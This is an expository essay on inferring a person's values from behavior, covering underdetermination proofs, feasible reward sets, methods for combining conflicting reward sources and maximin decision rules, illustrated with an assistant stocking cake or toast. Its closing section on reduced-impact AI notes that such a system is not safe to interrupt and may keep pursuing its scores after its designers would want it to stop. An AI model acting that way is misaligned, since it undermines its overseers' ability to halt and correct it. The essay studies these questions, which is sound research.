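# Acting conservatively when behavior does not settle what a person values

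## Why behavior leaves several explanations of a person's values standing

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf needs some idea of what that person wants, and the most plentiful evidence is what the person does. Economists have inferred preferences from choices since at least the 1940s. Since about 2000, computer scientists have done the same with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's actions and infers the goals that would explain them. The method can work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

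People procrastinate, give in to temptation and misjudge their chances in regular patterns, but most of this work assumes that they choose well or make only random mistakes. Once an observer allows for these patterns, any action has at least two explanations: the person wanted the result, or the person made a mistake. An assistant that picks the wrong explanation may work against the person it serves. One cautious response is to consider several explanations and act in a way that is acceptable under all of them. How well this can work depends on how many explanations fit the behavior, and that number is very large.

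Alice, for example, says she wants toast but usually eats cake. A software assistant that does her shopping has to decide whether to stock cake, toast, both, or neither. Her eating habits fit two explanations. If she chooses well, she wants cake, despite what she says. If she keeps giving in to temptation, she wants toast, and every cake the assistant buys makes her life a little worse.

### Reward functions, policies and planners

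A *reward function* represents a person's values by assigning each outcome or action a number for how good it is for that person. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation. Alice's policy covers what she takes when cake and toast are both on the shelf, what she takes when there is only toast, and what she answers when someone asks what she would like, since talking is also an action.

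A *planner* is the process that turns a person's values, represented by a reward function, into behavior, and it includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A planner p takes a reward function R and outputs a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A perfectly rational planner outputs the policy that earns the most reward, while a short-sighted one outputs a policy that does well today and badly next month.

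A pair (p, R) that reproduces the observed behavior is a *decomposition* of it. The observer wants to infer R but sees at most π. Since p is also unobserved, there are two unknowns and one observation.

### Any reward function fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that more data does not settle what a person values, however many environments the observer watches. Their observer already knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, and exactly how the world responds to each action, so further observation would add nothing. They proved that even then, for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

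To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever the reward function, so p(R) = π for every R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it shows that agreement with behavior puts no restriction on the reward function. Alice might value cake, toast, or the number of crumbs on the floor, and for each of these there is a planner under which she would act exactly as she does. This is called *underdetermination*, meaning that many decompositions into a planner and a reward function fit all possible observations of behavior equally well.

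Assigning probabilities to the reward functions does not solve this problem. To work out how likely Alice's behavior is if she values toast, an observer has to add up its likelihood under every planner she might have, weighting each planner by how plausible it was beforehand. Her behavior does not supply those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not imply what ought to be without a further premise. They also note that whatever an ignorant learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

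They single out three decompositions that anyone can build mechanically from a policy:

- **The indifferent pair.** The planner outputs π regardless of its input, and the reward function is zero everywhere. Alice cares about nothing and eats cake because that is what she does.
- **The greedy pair.** The planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other. Alice's one value is to behave exactly as she behaves.
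- **The anti-greedy pair.** The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other. Alice hates whatever she does and unerringly does it.

Alice has never made a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, but everything she has done is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

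Preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do, does not rule out these pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Running a decomposition's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no program for a decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each degenerate pair consists of that shortest program plus a few instructions, such as "return zero" or "loop over the actions and keep the largest", so its complexity is close to the minimum. A decomposition that people would find sensible must also specify that an irrelevant number seen beforehand sways what people will pay, by how much, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Every sensible decomposition (p,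 R) also has a mirror image (−p, −R), where −R reverses the sign of every number in R and the planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and the program grows by only two minus signs. Describing a person as pursuing her values fairly well is therefore about as simple as describing her as pursuing the exact opposite of her values with the same skill.

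Complexity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible decomposition has a one-character name, so the result holds only for languages that express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible decompositions are longer than degenerate ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of effort have not produced a method for separating values from errors. A critic can answer that a sensible decomposition might be long and still be the shortest way to generate Alice's behavior, if her brain really does work roughly that way. The critic can add that theories in physics also have contrived rivals, such as a "law" that simply lists everything that ever happens, and physicists still use simplicity to choose between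 theories.

This reply is weaker against the sign-flipped pair. Even if the sensible pair is the shortest of all, the sign-flipped pair is longer only by the code for two negations. If each additional bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, a gap of three bits, for example, gives odds of eight to one in favor of the sensible pair. Those are poor odds for an assistant deciding between helping Alice and doing the reverse.

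Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as before, and so are the greedy pairs if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favors the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favors the greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three pairs, but a hybrid that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others can still meet this requirement, because its complexity can be divided between the planner and the reward function in any proportion.

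### What more observation can fix

Inverse reinforcement learning had an ambiguity problem long before researchers considered irrational planners, and that older problem is much more tractable. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divided it into two parts. One part is the scale on which rewards are measured. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every possible environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because the second set is the first shifted and rescaled. This ambiguity is harmless as long as there is only one reward function to optimize.

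The other part arises because a single environment tests only some of a person's trade-offs. Suppose the observer knows that Alice chooses well. When she takes cake over toast, the observer learns that cake ranks higher, though not by how much. Move the cake to a shop ten minutes away, and her choice now gives a bound on the difference. In Amin and Singh's setting every observed policy imposes a set of linear inequalities on the reward function, and each new environment adds more. A learner that can design the environments freely needs only a small number of them, growing logarithmically, to pin the rewards down except for their units. (A reward function that is the same everywhere always survives, since it makes every action as good as any other.)

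In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) counted how much a person's choices leave undetermined about her rewards when she favors better actions but chooses with some randomness. With three situations and four actions in each, there are twelve rewards to find, but the frequencies of her choices supply only nine independent numbers, which leaves three free. If the observer can also watch someone with the same rewards who discounts the future at a different rate, or who lives in a sufficiently different environment, the observer can determine the rewards except for a single constant added to all of them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which two or three such environments are enough.

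All of these results require the observer to know the planner. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assume one that follows a formula whose degree of randomness the observer knows. Without that knowledge, the observer can adjust the assumed planner to reproduce Alice's behavior in a new environment too. If she walks ten minutes for cake, she may love cake, or she may have a strong craving. If she orders toast a week in advance, she may think more clearly that far ahead, or she may want her shopping list to look respectable. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are only boundedly rational.

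A person's errors can affect behavior in exactly the same way as a difference in circumstances. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. Suppose the user recognizes 90 percent of successes but mistakes 30 percent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then appears to succeed 60 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5). Over any length of time, the user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of a user who perceives results correctly in a world where the true rate is 60 percent. A method that uses only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which of the two users made them.

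Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect one kind of bias, in which users ignore bad news more the more confident they already are. The observer forces a run of failures on the user's favorite option and sees whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps choosing it. But the test compares two models of the user that the observer wrote down in advance. An observer without those models could read the same persistence as fondness for the option.

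Alice's statement that she wants toast does not settle what she values, because making it is part of her policy, and a planner can account for it like anything else she does. Armstrong (2020) points out in *Learning human preferences* that one of the simplest explanations of a person's conduct and statements together is that the person is always rational and the statements are "speech acts", said for effect like those of a dishonest politician. Adding everything anyone has written about human psychology does not rule out this explanation, because those writings could be speech acts too.

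Knowing how a person's brain reaches a decision rules out more explanations than behavior alone, but it does not settle what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and have judged from his confident manner that she will lose. These explanations involve different algorithms, so an observer who could read her algorithm could tell them apart, but only by knowing which quantity in it represents her probability of winning, and quantities in a brain are not labeled.

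### Four readings of Alice

Four decompositions of Alice's behavior show how differently an assistant might have to act. The numbers are invented, and each measures how good one way of stocking the shelf would be for her. "Both" means half a shelf of each food, so its value falls near the middle. "Nothing" is set to 0 in every row.

| Decomposition | Cake | Toast | Both | Nothing | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
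| D1: she chooses well | 10 | −4 | 4 | 0 | Takes the food with the higher value; says whatever sounds sensible |
| D2: she gives in to temptation | −6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Names the food with the higher value; takes cake whenever it is there |
| D3: D1 with every sign reversed | −10 | 4 | −4 | 0 | Takes the food with the lower value; says whatever sounds sensible |
| D4: D2 with every sign reversed | 6 | −8 | −2 | 0 | Names the food with the lower value; takes cake whenever it is there |

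Each row reproduces what Alice does when both foods are on the shelf. Under D1 she takes cake because 10 is more than −4, and she says "toast" because toast is the respectable answer. Under D2 she says "toast" because toast really is worth more to her, and then the cake is there and she eats it. D3 has her choosing cake because it is the worse of the two, −10 against 4. Under D4 she eats the cake out of temptation, as in D2, but what she says is the reverse of what she values, so she names the food worth −8. (She only *usually* eats cake. An occasional slice of toast changes nothing here, since a planner can reproduce occasional exceptions as well.)

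D3 and D4 are hard to take seriously because hardly anyone believes that Alice expertly pursues what is bad for her, or that she reliably announces the opposite of what she values. That disbelief comes from what people already think about one another, not from her behavior, which all four rows fit equally well. Yet the best purchase depends on which row is true: cake under D1 and D4, toast under D2 and D3.

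### Choosing one reading or keeping several

One response is to choose a single decomposition by adding a *normative assumption*, a premise about what the person values or which of their choices are mistakes. Behavior alone cannot supply this premise. Assuming that people are at least weakly rational rules out D3, and assuming that what Alice says in a calm moment counts for more than what she does in front of a cake favors D2 over D1. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge each other's wants and errors and often agree, which on their result is possible only because people share assumptions of this kind. In a later essay, Armstrong leaves open how many such assumptions a machine would need. A few labeled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for it to make sense of everything else people have written about them, or the two might be so entangled in the brain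 that it goes wrong as soon as it goes beyond the examples.

Researchers who infer rewards in practice nearly always commit in this way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), for example, treats a person as having one fixed reward function and varying only in how many steps ahead they look. Experiments on human planning partly support this assumption. But none of the paper's planners pursues the opposite of its reward function, so the method excludes a reading like D3 regardless of the data.

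Assuming the wrong planner can lead to bad inferences about what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had a program infer their rewards. When the program assumed random slips but the simulated person had a systematic bias, the inference could be worse than the program's initial guess. When the program had the right model, bias could even improve the inference. In a driving task with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the behavior revealed almost nothing about which one the driver had (an information gain of 0.004). A driver who planned only three steps ahead revealed far more (0.696). Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows real people's true reward functions to check the inferences against. Asking volunteers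 to report theirs would raise the same problem, because it would require a theory of how reports relate to values.

Alternatively, the learner can avoid committing to one decomposition. It keeps a *candidate set* of the decompositions, or the reward functions taken from them, that it still treats as possible, and looks for an action that is acceptable under all of them. If the set contains only D1 and D2, stocking both foods is acceptable because it is worth 4 to Alice under D1 and 2 under D2, whereas stocking only cake or only toast would harm her under one of them. But D3 and D4 fit her behavior just as well, and under them, stocking both is worth −4 and −2.

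## Which explanations are kept as candidates

A learner that keeps every decomposition of Alice's behavior learns nothing from watching her. Any reward function fits any behavior, so the candidate set would be the same if she ate toast every day. Whatever the assistant buys, one candidate rates it the best possible purchase and another rates it the worst.

D1 to D4 show the problem on a small scale. Suppose the assistant gives each a probability of one quarter and averages the value of each purchase. Cake averages zero, because the 10 under D1 cancels the −10 under D3 and the −6 under D2 cancels the 6 under D4. Toast and a shelf of both also average zero, the same as an empty shelf, so the assistant has no reason to prefer any purchase to any other.

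A useful candidate set must therefore exclude most decompositions. Researchers have done this by limiting how badly or how randomly a person is assumed to choose, listing the mistakes the person might make, or looking for values that lie between conflicting pieces of evidence. Each method needs a normative assumption, so choosing the set is arguably already a judgment about what the person values.

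### Limiting how badly the person chooses

In inverse reinforcement learning, the *feasible set* contains the reward functions that fit a person's behavior under a stated assumption about how well the person chooses. Let J(π, R) be the total reward that policy π earns on average under the reward function R, and let J*(R) be the most that any policy could earn. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, whose algorithm Rob-ReL guards against the worst reward function in such a set, give these definitions among others:

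- **Optimal person:** {R : J(π, R) = J*(R)}. Her policy earns as much as any policy could.
- **Noisily rational person:** {R : π maximizes J(π, R) + β·H(π)}. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and β is the weight she gives to randomness. In a single choice, this makes the probability of each option proportional to e^(R/β), so she usually takes the better option and sometimes a worse one.
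- **t-suboptimal person:** {R : J(π, R) ≥ J*(R) − t}. Her policy falls short of the best one by at most t, for any reason.

Suppose Alice chooses cake over toast nine times out of ten, and each food gives her a reward between 0 and 1. Let x be the reward of cake minus the reward of toast, so x lies between −1 and 1. If she is optimal, x must be 0, because she would choose both foods only if they were equally good. If she is noisily rational, x is β times the natural logarithm of 9, or about 0.22 when β is 0.1.

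If she is t-suboptimal, x can take a range of values. When cake is better, she makes a mistake one time in ten and loses 0.1x on average. When toast is better, she makes a mistake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 times the difference. Keeping both losses below t gives a range from −t/0.9 to 10t, cut off at −1 and 1:

| Largest loss allowed (t) | Values of x in the feasible set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
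| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.45 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 (every reward function) |

The set only grows as t rises. A strong preference for toast, which D2 describes, enters last, because x = −1 requires t = 0.9, where the bound excludes nothing. The bound also cannot distinguish D2 from D3, because it depends only on how much she loses by taking the cake. In both, she strongly prefers toast to cake, and they differ only in why she takes the cake.

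A minimum loss can matter as much as a maximum. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the feasible set for a person whose loss lies in a known range from L to U. If the assistant assumes that Alice loses at least 0.2 on average, it rules out every reward function that favors cake, because none of them implies a loss above 0.1. Only values of x below about −0.22 remain, so the same behavior, choosing cake nine times in ten, now implies that she wants toast.

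Lazzati and colleagues also proved that a learner cannot estimate the whole feasible set efficiently when the environment has very many situations. They suggest scoring each reward function by the loss it implies. A learner can then check any particular candidate without describing the entire set, but it still needs a way to choose which candidates to check.

This example also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some limit, feasible sets are unbounded, so researchers often restrict rewards to between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) showed in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that treating all reward functions within those limits as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen anything.

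### Combining people who make different mistakes

Adding evidence can shrink the feasible set, because the true reward function must be consistent with all of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) found that adding the behavior of sub-optimal experts to that of an optimal expert can shrink the set considerably.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, dropped the assumption that someone acts optimally. They set a limit on how suboptimal each simulated person could be and kept only the reward functions that satisfied all the limits. In one test, people crossed a 20-by-20 grid containing 20 portals that worked as shortcuts, and each person knew how to use only one portal. The error, measured as how far the truly best routes fell short of optimal under the learned reward function, dropped from 0.389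 with one person to 0.043 with twenty. A standard method, which fits one reward function on the assumption that everyone is noisily rational, barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, with five simulated people who could each use only one of the five tools needed. With their method, the model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for the standard method. A constant reward function would have scored 50 percent.

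Combining evidence from these people worked so well because they made different mistakes. If everyone the assistant watches gives in to cake, watching more of them does not restore toast as a candidate. The method also assumes that the bounds are correct. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but checking performance for Alice would require already knowing what she values.

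### Limiting randomness and listing mistakes

A learner that assumes noisy rationality can keep a range of values for β instead of one. If β lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and Alice chooses cake nine times in ten, x lies between 0.22 and 0.88. No range of positive values for β gives a negative x, because noise alone cannot make someone take the worse food nine times out of ten. This set of explanations therefore excludes D2.

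Letting the rationality parameter β vary can still help when people's judgments are more reliable on some questions than on others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. In its tests, three out of every four judgments were biased. Varying β from question to question gave 67.6 percent accuracy on one dataset and 49.2 percent on another, while methods with a fixed or random β stayed near 2 and 10 percent. But the method uses one value of β for each question and corrects the judgments instead of keeping several interpretations of them.

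A list of named biases can admit D2 while excluding D3, which limits on loss and randomness cannot do. The learner writes down a planner for each bias it considers possible, such as short-sightedness or giving in to temptation, and keeps the reward functions that reproduce the behavior under at least one of these planners. This admits D2, since temptation is on the list, but not D3, since nobody lists "expertly pursues what is bad for her" as a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work in which Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with such biases, including hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards.

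It is hard to know when the list is complete. Psychologists have described hundreds of biases, and people also forget things and hold false beliefs. A short list may omit the explanation for Alice's behavior, but each explanation added lets more reward functions fit what she does.

### Keeping what lies between two conflicting sources

The example of Alice's cake and toast comes from *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021). In the paper's starting problem, one program infers from Alice's words that she wants toast, while another infers from her actions that she wants cake. Both programs assign high confidence to their conclusions, so at least one of them must rely on a bad model of Alice, but nobody knows which.

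Bayes' rule is the usual way to combine evidence. It multiplies the probabilities that each piece of evidence would have if a given reward function were true. The result is unreliable when the models that supply those probabilities are wrong. Suppose a person asks for toast but eats a lot of cake. The model of speech assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a person who wants cake asking for toast, and the model of behavior assigns 1 in 10,000 to a person who wants toast eating this much cake. If the other two likelihoods are close to 1 and both desires were equally likely at the start, cake is favored ten to one. The assistant would be about 91 percent sure of cake because of two tiny probabilities, at least one of which comes from a model that failed to predict what the person said or did.

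Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead retreat to a broader distribution over reward functions. They assume that the assistant has to act now but can learn more later, so it should get on with what is clearly wanted, ask about the rest, and avoid closing off options. From this they derive four desiderata for the distribution:

- **Support for mixed reward functions.** Each source might be wrong about different things. The distribution should therefore include every reward function that takes its value for each feature (cake, toast and so on) from one source or the other.
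- **Support for intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest, and the choices are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Each source points to one end of the list. The distribution should also include reward functions that favor the two flights in the middle.
- **Informativeness.** Where both sources lead to the same behavior, the distribution should too. If both have a household robot washing dishes with soap, it should not have to ask about soap.
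- **Balance.** Each source's preferred behavior should come up about equally often, so that the source with the larger numbers does not drown out the other.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the distribution from behavior. It produces each candidate in three steps:

1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a batch of runs in the environment. In each run, an agent pursues the first source's reward function with probability b and the second source's otherwise.
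3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function under which a noisily rational agent would behave, on average, like the whole batch.

A batch might contain seven runs in which the agent makes toast and three in which it makes cake. The candidate is then a reward function that explains this mixture. Repeating the steps gives candidates across the whole range between the two sources.

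They proved that, whatever Alice's true reward function is, the worst true return from pursuing any MIRD candidate equals the worse of the two returns from pursuing the original sources. This holds because each candidate leads to a weighted mixture of the two original behaviors, and in their setting the true return of a mixture is the same weighted mixture of the two returns. If D2 is true, pursuing toast is worth 8 and pursuing cake is worth −6, so a candidate that pursues toast a fraction α of the time is worth 8α − 6(1 − α), which is never below −6. They call this the best possible bound for combining rewards. It gives no protection if both sources are badly wrong, and even with one good source, it guarantees only the return from pursuing the bad one.

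### The kitchen where the desiderata conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested MIRD and six other ways of combining rewards in a simulated kitchen. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or avocado toast. None of these steps can be undone. The first reward source gives 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the second gives 0 for cake and 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent plans with a version of attainable utility preservation, which penalizes actions that make it harder to serve some candidate reward function later.

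If the sources can be wrong about different features, both of the 3s might be mistakes. The mixed reward function with 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta is then a real possibility, and the agent should leave the flour alone. But neither source on its own would lead to pasta. If this shared behavior is informative, the agent can rule out pasta and should make dough, which it needs for both cake and toast.

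MIRD made dough, which used up the flour. A variant called MIRD-IF, which simulates its runs using all the mixed reward functions, kept the flour, as did the other methods that include those functions. How wide the set should be therefore depends on how the sources fail. If one source is right as a whole, MIRD-IF delays the pasta needlessly, but if each is partly right, MIRD uses up flour that Alice needed.

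In another test, both sources favored cake, one with a value of 1 and the other with about 0.1. The agents using six of the seven methods baked it. The seventh method put a bell curve around the average of the sources, which left roughly a one-in-five chance that cake was bad for Alice, so its agent did not bake. A set of candidate explanations can be so wide that the agent hesitates even when all its evidence agrees.

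These experiments are small. The kitchen is a toy grid, the reward functions are simple weighted sums, and the researchers wrote most of them by hand. The experiments also did not test whether an agent could use the broader distribution to ask good questions, which was one reason for wanting it.

### Sets drawn from what people believe

The person supplying the evidence may also be mistaken about what they are judging. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, derive a candidate set from this possibility. They cite a case in which evaluators rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A learner given the evaluators' beliefs can attribute the reward to grasping.

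Lang and Forré's *human belief model* specifies which features the person cares about, how strongly each feature is really present in each piece of behavior, and how strongly the person believes it is present. The learner then keeps every way of valuing the features that would have produced the person's feedback, given those beliefs. Lang and Forré call what is left undecided the *ambiguity*.

In one example, someone rates four pieces of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, but the rater misses it and believes none of the four has one. The ratings therefore give no evidence of how the rater values vulnerabilities, and the candidate set includes reward functions that favor them. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the rater notices leaves only one candidate, even though the earlier mistake is still in the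 data.

This requires knowing the rater's beliefs, which nobody knows exactly. Lang and Forré show that a learner can use a broader model of those beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the true model can. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but if the feedback removes all of it, the learner still reaches the right answer. They suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but they do not try this in their paper, which is theoretical.

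Other recent work on errors in human feedback either corrects the errors or allows for them without identifying their source. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do affect which of its actions they prefer, and that wrong beliefs can lead to worse policies. It suggests making those beliefs more accurate before asking people for their preferences. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps all the reward functions within a chosen distance of the one learned from feedback. A larger distance guards against bigger errors in the learned function. But distance is a crude way to choose candidates, because a distance large enough to reach "Alice wants toast" from "Alice wants cake" also includes many reward functions that nobody has any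 reason to believe.

### Leaving out the truth or letting in an absurdity

A candidate set can wrongly exclude the person's real values or include values that nobody would seriously attribute to them. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) compares closely related errors in robots that learn from demonstrations. In its example, a person with limited control of a robot arm tries to teach it to carry coffee upright, but the best they can do is spill three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have made any movement concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee, because many other movements would have spilled less. If the robot instead assumes they could have done little else, it keeps both the explanation that they wanted to spill the coffee and the explanation that they wanted to keep it upright.

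They proved that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person becomes certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates the person learns nothing. They recommend erring toward underestimation, which their simulations and a user study supported. The argument partly applies to candidate sets, because more evidence can narrow a set that is too wide but cannot restore a candidate that the learner has ruled out.

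The learner may not notice that it has ruled out the true reward function. A reward function that is the same everywhere satisfies every bound on Alice's mistakes, so the set of candidates is never empty, even when the bound is false. If Alice strongly prefers toast and the assistant has set t at 0.05, it can watch her eat cake for years without any sign that the bound is wrong.

Keeping too wide a set of candidates does more harm to a learner that must find an action acceptable under every candidate than to one that is only trying to learn. For example, adding D3 to a set of D1 and D2 rules out stocking both foods and leaves an empty shelf as the only harmless option.

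## Choosing the option whose worst case is best

An assistant that has narrowed its candidates to D1 and D2 still has to decide what to buy, because D1 favors cake and D2 favors toast. It could weigh the two readings of Alice by their likelihood, or it could choose the purchase that turns out least badly if the reading less favorable to that purchase is true.

### Averaging over the candidates

Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to D1 and 1 − p to D2. On average, cake is worth 16p − 6, toast 8 − 12p, and both together 2 + 2p. Toast is the best purchase when p is below 3/7, cake is best when p is above 4/7, and buying both is best in between. An assistant that moves from 40 percent confidence in D1 to 60 percent therefore switches from toast to cake. At 60 percent, it accepts a 40 percent chance of a purchase worth −6 to Alice, although stocking both foods would do her no harm under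 either reading.

Averaging makes planning simple because the learner can combine all its candidate reward functions into one mean reward function and plan for that alone. A policy's return under the sum of two reward functions is the sum of its returns under each, so the policy with the highest average return across the candidates is also the best policy for their mean. Lazzati and Metelli proved this and worked out the mean for three common assumptions about how people choose, using a prior that makes every policy equally likely before the learner sees any behavior.

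If the person chooses optimally, the mean reward function, once shifted and rescaled, matches the greedy pair's reward function in the situations where the learner saw her. It gives 1 to each action she took and 0 to every other. In one of the paper's simulations, an expert moved right across a grid for a few steps and stopped. When the controls were then reversed, so that the action for "right" moved the agent left, an agent following the policy planned for the mean still tried to replay the expert's actions. Averaging comes close to imitation when the prior carries no information about the person.

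A more informative prior has to come from somewhere other than behavior. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) took it from examples that pair behavior with the reward function behind it. A network trained on such pairs to minimize squared error learns to predict the average reward among examples whose behavior looks alike. They proved that this is the best possible inference on average, given enough data and if new behavior comes from the same distribution as the examples. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered rewards even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The researchers knew the robots' true rewards, but anyone labeling examples of Alice's behavior would first have to decide whether eating the cake was a mistake.

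Averaging also lets opposite readings of Alice cancel, as happened when all four were equally likely. If the assistant keeps only D1, D2 and D3 and treats them as equally likely, D1 and D3 cancel, even though one is sensible and the other absurd. The choice then depends only on D2, so the assistant buys toast.

### The maximin rule

*Maximin* chooses the option whose value is highest under the candidate that rates it worst. (Some authors call the same rule minimax, because it minimizes the largest loss.) If C is the candidate set and J(π, R) is, as before, what policy π earns on average under R, the learner chooses the policy that maximizes

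min J(π, R) over all R in C.

The rule needs no probabilities, only the candidates and the values they give each option. For Alice, the worst values are:

| Purchase | With D1 and D2 | With D3 added | With D4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | −6 | −10 | −10 |
| Toast | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Both | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only D1 and D2 in the set, the assistant stocks both foods, which guarantees Alice at least 2. It can raise the worst-case average by choosing at random. If it stocks both with probability 6/7 and only toast with probability 1/7, the average is 20/7, or about 2.86, under both D1 (6/7 × 4 − 1/7 × 4) and D2 (6/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 8).

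This higher guarantee holds only on average, before the draw. About one week in seven, Alice finds only toast, which is worth −4 to her if D1 is true. That may be acceptable for weekly shopping, where good and bad weeks even out, but it is harder to defend for a decision the assistant makes only once.

Maximin also depends on probabilities more than it appears to. Suppose an averaging assistant gives D1 a probability of 3/7 and D2 a probability of 4/7. Both foods together and toast alone are each worth 20/7 on average, while cake alone is worth only 6/7. No purchase or lottery can average more than 20/7 under this prior, so none can guarantee more than 20/7 under both candidates. Maximin therefore does as well as averaging with the least favorable prior, which is the prior that makes the best available option worth the least.

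The implied probabilities of D1 and D2 depend on the payoffs instead of on Alice. If a shop introduced a better kind of toast, the probabilities would change, although nobody would have learned anything about what she wants. This is a valid objection to defending them as the right prior for someone with no evidence about which candidate is true, but it matters less if the aim is to avoid harming her than if the aim is to describe her accurately.

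### A guarantee against making things worse

AI safety researchers have considered using maximin to build a *reduced-impact AI*, which avoids large changes to the world because its designers are unsure what goal to give it. The designers supply a set of utility functions, which work like reward functions but score whole outcomes. They shift each function so that its expected score is zero if the AI shuts down immediately, though this choice of zero is open to dispute. The AI then follows the policy whose lowest expected score across these functions is highest.

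The AI can always shut down, which scores zero on every function. The policy that maximin selects therefore scores at least zero on average, even on the function where it does worst. If the right function is in the set, the AI does no expected harm by that function's measure compared with shutting down, even though nobody knows which function it is.

"On average" here means averaged using what the AI knows, which can differ from what the people around it know. Suppose the assistant does not know the date and can stock only one food at a time. A plan to stock cake on odd days and toast on even days averages 3 under D1 and 1 under D2, so it is better than an empty shelf under both. But anyone who knows today is an odd day can see that Alice will get only cake, which is worth −6 under D2. To rule out such plans, the designers would have to give the AI everything they know, and they cannot write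 all of it down. The AI also has to predict what would happen without it. For a powerful system, this may include hard questions such as whether people would later build a safe AI.

An AI that only avoids losses may do little that is useful. The designers can add a main goal u with a small weight ε, so that the AI maximizes ε times the expected score on u plus the lowest expected score in the set. The AI will then lower a function's expected score only if u gains enough to make up for it, so no function's expected score can fall by more than ε times the gain in u. If u can rise by at most 100 and ε is 0.01, no expected score falls by more than 1. This does not make the AI safe to interrupt. If it discovers halfway through that u was the wrong goal, it may next try to raise the scores it had lowered, when its designers would rather it stopped.

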